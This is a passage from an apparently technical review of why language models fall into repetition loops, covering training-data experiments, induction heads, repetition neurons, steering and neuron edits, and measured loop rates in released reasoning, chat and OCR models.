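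Models trained on the same text also behaved differently. Four Pythia models got stuck repeating a single token for 37% to 80% of the starts, whereas three GPT-Neo models trained on the same collection did so for at most 5%. Language alone therefore can't determine the outcome, at least in this artificial setting. The result depends heavily on that setting. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, four of six models stopped getting stuck this way.

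### Hard steps beside an easy cycle

Pipis and colleagues trace loops to errors in what a model has learned. Suppose that a model is copying a teacher's reasoning. At some point the teacher either takes the correct next step, with probability 1 − p, or goes back over old ground, with probability p. There are n equally common situations of this kind, each with its own correct step, and the model can't tell them apart. It has to use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for going back and q₁ to q_n for the n steps. Training minimises the average loss:

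−p log q₀ − (1 − p) × (1/n) × (log q₁ + … + log q_n)

Since the probabilities must add up to one, the minimum is at q₀ = p, with probability (1 − p)/n for each of the n steps.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the teacher moves forward 70% of the time, so greedy decoding from a perfect copy would always move forward. A model that cannot distinguish the five forward steps gives each one a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and going back 0.3, so greedy decoding goes back. Three indistinguishable steps would be enough for this to happen, since each would get 0.7/3, or about 0.23. If a retrieved passage let the model rule out three of the five steps, the remaining two would get 0.35 each and greedy decoding would move forward. Pipis and colleagues did not test this retrieval case.

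The proposition covers a single decision. A loop forms only if the model returns to the same decision and its confusion persists, even though its context now includes the failed attempt. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on an artificial task where they could observe this.

The task uses a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths lead out from the root, one of them to the goal. Each training example lists the connections under shuffled labels and then gives a walk, which moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and otherwise jumps back to the start. Only the root offers a choice of path. With greedy decoding, the trained model often alternated between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48% of cases, while picking one of the five paths at random would succeed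 in 20%.

Shortening the paths from four steps to two made the choice at the root easier to learn, and the looping almost disappeared. In a test with two-step paths and more node labels, a two-layer network returned from the root to the start about 10 times per walk and a one-layer network 53 times, while the original twelve-layer network never did. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the networks looped more when the choice was harder to learn.

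Raising the temperature got the model out of the cycle, but the model still had not learned the right path. In a version of the task where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner.

A real model shows some sign of the same mechanism. Pipis and colleagues took a competition problem on which a small reasoning model had looped, cut its answer off where the final loop began and sampled 50 continuations at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in 1 of the 50, compared with 34 of 50 continuations by the larger teacher model. This evidence comes from a single problem, and real reasoning doesn't divide neatly into "correct" and "cyclic" steps.

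### Errors that recur at the same decision

Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the task, the training walk chose one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and started again if it missed the goal. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but small errors made it slightly prefer some paths, and greedy decoding always picks the most probable one.

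The model's top prediction stayed the same in 80% of consecutive visits. If its errors were independent from one visit to the next, this would happen only about a fifth of the time, and the model would soon try all five paths. The second-ranked prediction also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never selects it, so the model wasn't merely copying its own earlier choices. On average, the model took its most-used path nearly 12 times, and it found the goal in 44% of cases.

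Sampling worked much better here than in the first task because the errors were small. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy was about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were about as long as the teacher's. Training on walks that favoured untried paths eliminated the greedy loops.

### How long a loop lasts

Once a loop has started, its length depends on the chance q that the model completes another cycle. If q is constant, the chance of at least m more cycles is q^m. Summing over m ≥ 1 gives the expected number of further cycles, q/(1 − q).

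| Chance of another cycle, q | Expected further cycles | Chance of at least 20 more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | about 1 in a million |
| 0.9 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 82% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 98% |

Going from 0.9 to 0.99 looks like a small change, but it makes the loop eleven times as long.

In practice, q tends to rise as the loop continues. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first star-graph task by making one training walk in a thousand an endless loop. These loops were too rare to noticeably affect the start of a walk, but after repeated returns to the root, the model's probability of returning again rose towards 1.

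In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) let q change between cycles and multiply the chances of staying in the loop on each one. A loop can then last forever, even under random sampling, if the chances of leaving shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the chances of leaving on successive cycles are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the loop will end, but its expected length is infinite. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of such loops never end.

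Nucleus sampling can make a loop impossible to leave. When the loop's next token has a probability of at least the chosen threshold p, nucleus sampling discards every alternative. In a ten-token loop where each token has a probability of 0.9, sampling from the model's full distribution completes another cycle only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), while nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 completes it every time. Greedy decoding repeats the loop as long as each token in it remains the most probable one.

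Chen and Wang checked how often this happens by feeding eleven open models passages repeated up to 200 times. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 made it impossible to leave the loop during the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the passages, depending on the model. Plain sampling did so for none of them. Because the researchers supplied the repetitions, these figures measure whether a model can escape a loop, not how often it enters one.

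Lowering the temperature makes a loop even harder to escape. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before nucleus sampling at 0.9, a token with an original probability of only about 0.82 excludes all the others from sampling.

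## Experiments on training data, repeated prompts and the network's internals

Researchers have tested the causes of repetition by changing a model's prompt, its training data, or individual parts of its network. The results suggest that loops are a side effect of copying. Models learn to copy earlier text because this helps them predict ordinary writing, and a loop can form when copying outweighs the other influences on the next word. The experiments give less evidence about why a loop starts.

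### Repeating a sentence in the prompt

Xu and colleagues measured self-reinforcement by repeating a sentence, such as "I love oranges", 100 times and recording the probability that a model gave each token. Their 750-million-parameter model had learned only from Wikipedia articles. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, and calculated three figures for each repetition:

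- the average probability of its tokens
- the share of its tokens that were more probable than in the first occurrence
- the share that were more probable and were also the model's top choice, so that greedy decoding would pick them

All three figures rose with more repetitions and then levelled off. One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens in all three kinds of text. The random strings are the most informative case because the model could not have predicted their tokens from grammar or topic.

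Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial probability and found stronger reinforcement in the more probable groups. Greedy decoding tends to produce such probable sentences. Sampling may therefore help both by producing less probable sentences and by interrupting repetition at random.

As in Chen and Wang's test, the researchers supplied the repetitions, so the experiment does not show why a model first repeats itself. It does suggest a risk for retrieval, though Xu and colleagues did not test that risk. A system that retrieves several near-identical passages puts repetition into the prompt before the model writes anything.

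Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, looked for the same effect in text that GPT-2 XL wrote itself. Whenever an n-gram recurred, they checked whether the model had given its tokens a higher average probability than at the previous occurrence. Their self-reinforcement ratio is:

SR_n = number of n-grams that recur with a higher average probability / total number of n-grams

The table gives the ratio as a percentage.

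| Decoding rule | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.1 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 37.8 |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 23.7 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

These figures do not show that sampling weakens reinforcement. The ratio's denominator includes n-grams that never recur, so a text with few repeats gets a low ratio even if the model reinforced every repeat. Greedy text had far more repeats (a diversity score of 0.20, compared with 0.92 for nucleus sampling).

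Both experiments used models that are tiny by present standards, and Zhu and colleagues left open whether larger ones behave the same way. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found the same rise in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that can listen and talk at the same time. The researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counted how often each model said it over the next 20 seconds. The more times they inserted it, the more often both models repeated it.

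### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that models repeat themselves because they learn from text that contains repetition. They used five datasets: Wikipedia articles, web pages, legal documents, medical papers and scientific preprints. They sorted each by rep-2, the percentage of duplicate 2-grams, divided it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a small GPT-2 model on each part. Within each dataset, more repetitive training text led to more repetitive output. The models also amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

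Repetitive documents may also differ from others in topic and format, so this correlation does not establish the cause. Li and colleagues therefore kept the text the same and changed which parts of it the model could use during training. Their method, repetition dropout, finds every pair of adjacent tokens that occurs more than once in a training passage. For each pair, there is a 60% chance that it hides all occurrences from the attention mechanism, the part of the network that draws on earlier tokens. The model then has to predict the next token without using the hidden ones. The method hides nothing when the model later generates text.

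As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table shows rep-2 for text generated with greedy decoding.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Random tokens hidden | Repeated pairs hidden | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 47 | 38 | 10 | 4 |
| Legal documents | 52 | 39 | 10 | 3 |
| Web pages | 74 | 63 | 25 | 5 |

Hiding repeated pairs worked much better than hiding random tokens on all three datasets. This is good evidence that these models loop partly because they have learned to rely on earlier copies.

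That reliance also helps the model predict human writing. Repetition dropout worsened its perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 22.0 to 28.3. To see why, Li and colleagues looked at 300 repeated word pairs. About half served a grammatical function, a quarter were tied to the topic, and a quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrences noticeably lowered the probability of the topic words but hardly affected the rest. For example, an article about a species of lobster keeps using the species' name, and a model that can use the earlier occurrences predicts the name more easily.

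### Does training data explain the other theories?

Earlier researchers had blamed loops on high-inflow words, the training objective or self-reinforcement, and each group had a remedy that worked to some degree. Li and colleagues also argue that these remedies all work because they penalise repetition in the training data.

They tested this on Fu and colleagues' method of merging high-inflow pairs into single tokens, and on ScaleGrad, a training method that penalises words the text has already used. They applied each remedy only to repeated words, then to an equal number of randomly chosen words.

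| Remedy, trained on Wikipedia articles | Share of training words affected | Rep-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47 |
| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31% | 42 |
| Merge only those that repeat | 8% | 44 |
| Merge a random selection | 8% | 52 |
| ScaleGrad on all earlier words | 100% | 12 |
| ScaleGrad only on words that repeat | 19% | 18 |
| ScaleGrad on a random selection | 19% | 23 |

The high-inflow results support the claim, though the full benefit was only five points. Merging only the repeated pairs kept most of that benefit, and merging random pairs made things worse.

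The ScaleGrad results support it much less. Penalising repeated words lowered rep-2 by 30 points, but penalising randomly selected words lowered it by 24, so most of the improvement did not depend on targeting repetition. For self-reinforcement, Li and colleagues give examples of text that no longer loops but report no comparable test.

Training data is therefore an important cause, but the other explanations still apply. Vera Zúñiga's comparison of the Pythia and GPT-Neo models also suggests this.

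Li and colleagues also tested larger models of the time. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and changed little beyond that. The 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive. They also further trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with a rep-2 of 5.5, and the rep-2 of the model's output fell from 48 to 15. When they instead trained it on Wikipedia sentences in the same format, which had a rep-2 of 10.3, the output's rep-2 rose to 54. But Alpaca differs from Wikipedia in more than repetition, so this comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

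Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a cleaner test of where copying comes from. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens. They trained one in the usual way. For the other, they excluded from the training signal every token that the model could have predicted by copying, meaning the second token of any pair that had already occurred in the text. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

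The researchers then gave the models a random string of tokens followed by most of a second copy, and checked whether they could predict the next token. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model succeeded 93.7% of the time and the other one 13.3%. A third model, whose training ignored the same number of tokens chosen at random, scored 93.5%. Learning from repeated text therefore builds the ability to copy, and the smaller amount of training does not explain the difference.

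Copying was also partly separate from other skills. On 34 tasks whose answers were usually not in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other examples, the model with weak copying averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. These tests measured copying but not how often the models looped.

### How the network copies

A Transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) identifies a type, the induction head, that completes patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more probable the next time A appears.

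Şahin and colleagues describe how an induction head repeats earlier text. Suppose a story contains the name "Captain Elias". A head in an earlier layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it, so "Elias" carries a record of "Captain". When "Captain" appears again, the induction head finds the token with that record, "Elias", and raises the probability that it comes next. This also works for random tokens, which fits Xu and colleagues' results with random strings.

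*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a theory called "induction head toxicity". In a loop, every new token has an earlier match. According to the theory, induction heads then dominate the output and suppress the other heads' influence, so nearly all the probability goes to the copied token.

Between a language model's attention layers are layers of neurons, each of which produces a number, its activity, that depends on the text so far. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) searched for neurons that respond to repetition in four models with about two to three billion parameters. For each model, they collected 1,000 texts that fell into repetition and compared every neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average in the 30 tokens after. They called the neurons with the largest increases repetition neurons.

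They then set these neurons to zero while the models continued 100 other repetitive texts. The number of texts with repetition fell by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings, and switching off random neurons had less effect. Boosting the repetition neurons made normal texts repeat, but so did boosting random neurons in many cases. Disturbing a network in almost any way can cause repetition, so the reduction in repetition is the more convincing result.

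Hiraoka and Inui estimate that repetition neurons cause roughly 30% of repetition. The experiment cannot support this figure, because other parts of the network may take over when these neurons are turned off.

*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an experiment that switched off repetition neurons and induction heads in models that had to recognise a pattern from ten examples. Recall fell by 40% to 68% without 250 repetition neurons, by 50% to 77% without the strongest 3% of induction heads, and by more than 90% without both. The paper suggests that the heads detect a pattern and activate the neurons, which then make the output follow it. This is plausible, but the models were supposed to follow a pattern in this task, so the result may not apply to unintended loops.

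Mahaut and Franzon cut 16,000 human-written sentences short and had a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model continue them with greedy decoding. The model repeated itself in 82% of cases. The researchers then placed each repeated phrase twice in a new prompt, which led the model to continue the same repetition by copying.

The model's internal activity differed between loops that formed by themselves and those that followed repeated copies in the prompt, even though the output was identical. In the natural loops, the model gave the phrase a high probability from the start, and most attention heads made it slightly more likely. When the prompt contained the copies, the probability started low and rose quickly, and some heads made repetition less likely. Two heads that were active in the copying condition also became active in the natural loops, but only after about two cycles. Mahaut and Franzon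 suggest that a loop can begin through another mechanism and continue through copying once the context contains enough repetition.

Part of the difference in probability arises because the researchers chose natural prompts that had led to loops. They also measured what each head favoured without switching any heads off. The experiment therefore supports the claim that loops can involve different heads more strongly than the claim that those heads cause the loops.

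### Turning repetition up and down

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders to describe a network's activity. At each token, a layer's internal state is a list of numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba). A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that learns to rebuild this list by adding together a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

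Researchers can then change the model's behaviour by adding a feature to the internal state or subtracting it. This is called steering:

new state = old state + α × feature

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) released dictionaries of about 64,000 features for each layer of Qwen3-8B, with 50 or 100 active at a time. They collected texts in which the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly. For each repeated token, they compared the features at its first occurrence with those at its last. Because the token was the same both times, any difference was more likely to come from the repetition than from the token itself. A few features rose sharply when the repetition began and stayed high.

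The model began to repeat itself when the researchers strengthened these features in normal texts, and it repeated itself less when they weakened the features in texts prone to repetition. As in Hiraoka and Inui's experiment, the second result matters more, because it shows that the repetition the model produced on its own depends partly on these features.

Deng and colleagues expected harmless repetition to activate different features from those active in loops, but it activated the same ones. The features were highly active when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model restated the options in a multiple-choice test. They seem to represent repetition in general. Steering therefore does not identify a fault specific to loops or explain what activated the features in the first place. A model also needs these features for legitimate copying, such as quoting a retrieved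 passage, so weakening them permanently could impair that ability.

For that reason the team used the features to create bad examples for reinforcement learning instead of training the model to suppress them. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers and penalises poor ones, but endless repetition is too rare in normal training for a model to learn much from it, so the researchers steered one answer in each group into repetition. In tests of three Qwen3 models on about 10,000 other prompts, this method cut endless repetition to a very low level, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Effects on general ability were mixed.

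Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, found repetition features in GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They chose the features by strengthening candidates and keeping those that made the text repetitive, so the finding that these features can cause repetition partly follows from how they were chosen. Weakening the features reduced repetition, which is a test less dependent on that choice.

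### Editing a few neurons

Steering acts while a model is running, whereas Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, tried to remove loops permanently by changing a model's weights. They worked on Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google that loops on some long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every remaining entry.

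The researchers recorded a loop in each model and switched off one layer at a time to see which layers affected the next token in the loop. Within the most promising layers, they ranked neurons by their estimated influence on that token. They then tried different edits and counted loops in complete answers, including both exact loops and lists with at least four identical entries in a row.

On the prompts used to choose the edit, setting the three most influential neurons in one layer of E2B to zero reduced the number of loops in 128 answers from 13 to 4. Some loops remained, apparently because other neurons kept the repetition going. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output weights eliminated all the loops on these prompts.

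The one-neuron edit did much worse on new prompts and random seeds. It removed five loops but introduced three, so loops fell only from 6 to 4 in 96 answers. The number of answers that came to a natural end also fell, from 90 to 81. Editing one neuron can therefore fix loops on the prompts used to find that neuron, but there is little sign that the fix extends further.

Lazaridis and colleagues finally selected larger edits. The 26B model is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many small subnetworks (experts), so they disabled experts instead of neurons in that model.

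| Gemma 4 model | Components changed | Loops on the original prompts, of 128 | Loops on new prompts, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

On the new prompts, the total number of loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 answers. But four of the six new prompts were rewordings of old ones, and all the loops occurred on those four. No model looped on the other two, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, even before editing. The test therefore shows that the edits still reduce looping when prompts are reworded, but it doesn't show that they work on different tasks. The E2B edit also lowered the share of correct items listed from 80% to 70% on lists with a fixed set of answers.

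Lazaridis and colleagues compared each edit with five random edits of the same size in the same layers. The chosen edits beat all five for E4B, for E2B with its step-by-step reasoning mode off, and for 31B with that mode on. They did not beat all five for 26B or for E2B in reasoning mode, so in those cases there is no good evidence that the researchers had found components specific to looping.

The search for the right components was also unreliable. In E2B, switching off layers 13 to 15 affected the looping token most, but the edits that worked best were in layers 10 and 12. When the researchers repeated the search on six other loops for each model, the layer with the strongest effect never matched the one they originally selected. An edit can therefore stop a loop without identifying its source.

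The method worked to some extent outside Gemma. Editing 100 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B reduced the number of repetitive answers from 181 to 104 out of 400. The edit removed the detected repetition from 111 answers and made 34 others repetitive. Of those 111 answers, 54 still ran to the length limit, so removing the detected repetition often did not produce a finished answer.

The two larger Gemma models had a similar problem when the researchers allowed longer answers. After the edits, they produced fewer exact loops but could go on correcting themselves for thousands of tokens. The 31B model kept returning to the title of one television episode, rejecting its answer and starting again. Lazaridis and colleagues think the models lacked the facts they needed, which this kind of edit cannot supply. Retrieval could supply those facts, but the researchers did not test whether giving the models the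 missing titles would stop the repeated corrections.

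## Loops observed in released models

Loops still occur in models released in 2025 and 2026, but how often depends on the model, the task and the settings. With greedy decoding, one small reasoning model looped in three quarters of its answers to competition mathematics problems. Two tests from November 2026, which used random sampling on broader sets of prompts, found rates between 0.2% and 9%.

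### Reasoning models on competition mathematics

Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They collected 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no penalty on repeated words. An answer counted as a loop if any 30-gram occurred at least 20 times. The table gives the results at temperature zero under this rule and a stricter one that requires 60 occurrences.

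| Model | Loops, 20 occurrences | Loops, 60 occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |

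At temperature zero, the 20 answers to a problem differ only because of small numerical variations in the software. Each rate is therefore based mainly on 60 problems, and a gap of a few points, such as the one between the two Phi-4 models, is weak evidence of a real difference.

The DeepSeek and OpenThinker3 models in the table are distilled, meaning their developers trained them on answers from a larger "teacher" model. QwQ-32B is the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models. It looped in 4% of its answers, while the smaller of the two students looped in 30%. A perfect copy would loop no more often than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in learning, which they also studied in their star-graph experiments.

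Size probably explains part of the gap, since the student has about a twentieth as many parameters. It can't explain all of it, because the distilled 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped in 37% of its answers, nine times as often as QwQ-32B at the same size. But these two models differ in more than distillation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

Most models looped more often on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared loop rates at temperature 0 on the 20 hardest and 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones.

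The Phi-4 reasoning models often found the answer, presented it and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." This happened more often on easy problems, so a model can loop even when it isn't stuck on the problem.

On 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and student models again looped more than their teachers.

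Several models without a reasoning stage looped very little on the AIME problems, including Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct looped, though less than the reasoning models built on the same families. The comparison is imperfect because the token limits differed. Phi-4 could write at most 14,000 tokens and Qwen2.5-Math only 3,000, which left less room for a loop to develop. Pipis and colleagues partly allowed for this by requiring ten occurrences of a 30-gram, instead of 20, to count a loop.

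### Developers' advice on temperature

According to Pipis and colleagues, most providers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops rather than greedy decoding, as on the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, recommends a temperature of 0.7 for Arabic and 1.0 for English when the models reason at length.

In the AIME survey, loops became less common in every model as the temperature rose, and largely disappeared at the higher settings. The rates in the table therefore apply when users ignore the advice on temperature, for example because they want the same answer every time.

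### Statement loops and numerical loops

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, distinguish two kinds of loop. In a statement loop, the model repeats one or more sentences. In a numerical loop, it repeats a digit or group of digits for more than 500 tokens in total.

LoopBench is a set of 700 prompts for studying loops. Three of its seven tasks require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, that require the model to keep track of many steps. Every prompt includes an instruction not to skip steps. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild penalty on repeated tokens.

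| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% |

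Numerical loops affected every type of model, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. The Qwen2.5 models in the table, which have no reasoning stage, almost never produced statement loops.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict the AIME survey. In their data, however, statement loops became rarer with size in both reasoning families. The combined rate fell from 62% to 50% in the DeepSeek models, but in Qwen3 numerical loops became more common and the combined rate hardly changed. Loops on AIME problems are probably mostly repeated sentences, so the two studies may agree more than they appear to.

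Distilled models don't always loop more than other models of their size. The distilled model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B looped on 15% of the LoopBench prompts, compared with 29% for Qwen3-8B.

LoopBench rates are weak evidence about ordinary use because the researchers chose tasks that cause loops. When they gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B the 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, it looped on two (7%). The same model looped in 37% of its answers in Pipis and colleagues' survey, which used greedy decoding, no penalty, a different definition of a loop and an extra year of problems.

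### What happens before a loop

Duan and colleagues argue that a statement loop begins when a reasoning model gets stuck and keeps retrying instead of stopping. In 50 looping and 50 non-looping answers, they counted words such as "But" and "Wait" that often begin a sentence where the model reconsiders, and measured the model's attention to those words. Both measures peaked just before the repetition began.

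This shows that hesitation often precedes a loop, but not that it causes one. A model that cannot solve a problem may both hesitate and loop. The attention figure is weak as separate evidence, because a model will tend to attend more to these words when there are more of them.

Numerical loops seem to start differently. A long calculation can correctly produce a run of identical digits, such as the zeros in 0.0000. These digits fill the recent context, and the model continues the pattern after it should have stopped.

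A model's internal state may start to loop before its wording repeats. Duan and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping answers into 200 groups according to the model's internal state. In the answers they plotted, the model was already cycling through the same few groups while its sentences still differed.

Pipis and colleagues give two examples of loops from OpenThinker3-1.5B. In a problem about pairing letters, the model kept explaining in varying words that each pair goes in alphabetical order, and later began repeating one statement exactly. In a problem about numbers divisible by 22, it repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Rules that require exact matches detect such loops late or miss them.

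Looser rules also flag legitimate repetition. When Pipis and colleagues lowered the threshold to any 10-gram that occurs ten times, the measured loop rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. They read answers that only the looser rule had flagged and found that nearly all were false alarms, such as answers that reused a mathematical expression for good reason.

### Loops with ordinary sampling

The best evidence on models without a reasoning stage comes from De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,630 prompts at a temperature of 0.7, using nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer that reached the limit had fallen into a loop. Human reviewers then checked its judgments on the test prompts.

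| Model | Test prompts similar to the training prompts | Programming and medical prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8.6% | 1.1% |

The "training prompts" here are the mathematics, instruction-following and general-reasoning prompts that De Negri and colleagues used to develop a loop detector. The models looped roughly seven to sixteen times as often on these prompts as on programming and medicine prompts, so a single loop rate for a model would be misleading.

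Human review avoids much of the difficulty of detecting loops by rule. The reviewers overturned 17 verdicts, mostly because the model was still making progress through a long list of cases. The reported loop rates may be slightly low because they exclude answers that looped and then ended on their own.

De Negri and colleagues also tested whether the detector could warn of a loop before it began. They set it to raise a false alarm on about 5% of normal answers. For Apertus and Llama, the first alarm usually came before the loop, typically by 137 to 232 tokens, but for Mistral it usually came afterwards. The Apertus and Llama results support the idea that some loops develop before they are visible in the text.

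Random sampling prevents fewer loops on prompts that are especially difficult for a model. Lazaridis and colleagues ran the Gemma 4 models at a temperature of 0.7, and the smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts to list the constellations. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with its reasoning mode on, and in none with it off. These results show that severe looping can occur at normal settings. They do not measure how often users encounter it, because the researchers included prompts that they knew caused loops.

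When people checked 81 answers, 88% of those the detector had flagged contained loops, and it had found 82% of all the loops.

### How training changes the rate

Published looping rates for finished models may not show how prone to looping the models were during development. The developers of Jais 3 measured looping at each stage of training for six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. They used 3,061 prompts, mostly on code and mathematics, at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. They flagged any stretch of text that occurred at least four times in a row and covered at least 60 characters.

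| Jais 3 model | Before training on example answers | After training on example answers | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 16.5% | 31.1% | 0.2% |
| 3.7B | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.4% |
| 7B | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.1% |
| 32B | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 36B | 5.5% | 9.9% | 0.6% |
| 375B | 3.9% | 5.4% | 0.8% |

Training on example answers, many of which included long reasoning, increased looping in all six models. The developers then added a training stage aimed at loops, followed by reinforcement learning, and looping rates fell to about 1% or less.

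Before that treatment, the largest model looped least and the smallest looped most. In the finished models, the smallest has the lowest rate. A low rate in a released model may therefore reflect targeted training more than size or general ability. However, the developers used the same loop detector to create the training examples and to measure the result, so the final rates may leave out repetition that the detector misses.

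### Loops in practical tasks

Cardoso and colleagues measured loops in transcriptions of 496 scanned pages in Brazilian Portuguese. They counted an answer as a loop if it reached the token limit and contained repeated text.

| Model, as released | Pages with loops | Transcription score, maximum 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | 0.6% | 0.55 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.4% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 2.4% | 0.84 |
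| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 5.7% | 0.83 |
| GLM-OCR | 11.7% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 22.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 34.0% | 0.21 |

The models that transcribed worst looped most, but a model that rarely looped could still transcribe poorly. Qwen2.5-VL-3B looped on only three pages but scored much lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which looped on twelve. Newer models did not always loop less, as Qwen3-VL-8B looped more often than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

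Cardoso and colleagues work for the company that developed DharmaOCR, whose two models looped on one page and two pages respectively. The company designed the test around the language and document types it had trained those models for. Other models might loop less on documents closer to their own training data.

Loops also affect other users of the same system, because a looping answer runs to the token limit and occupies memory and processing time that other requests could use. Cardoso and colleagues report that in some cases one such answer nearly doubled the computing time for a whole set of requests.

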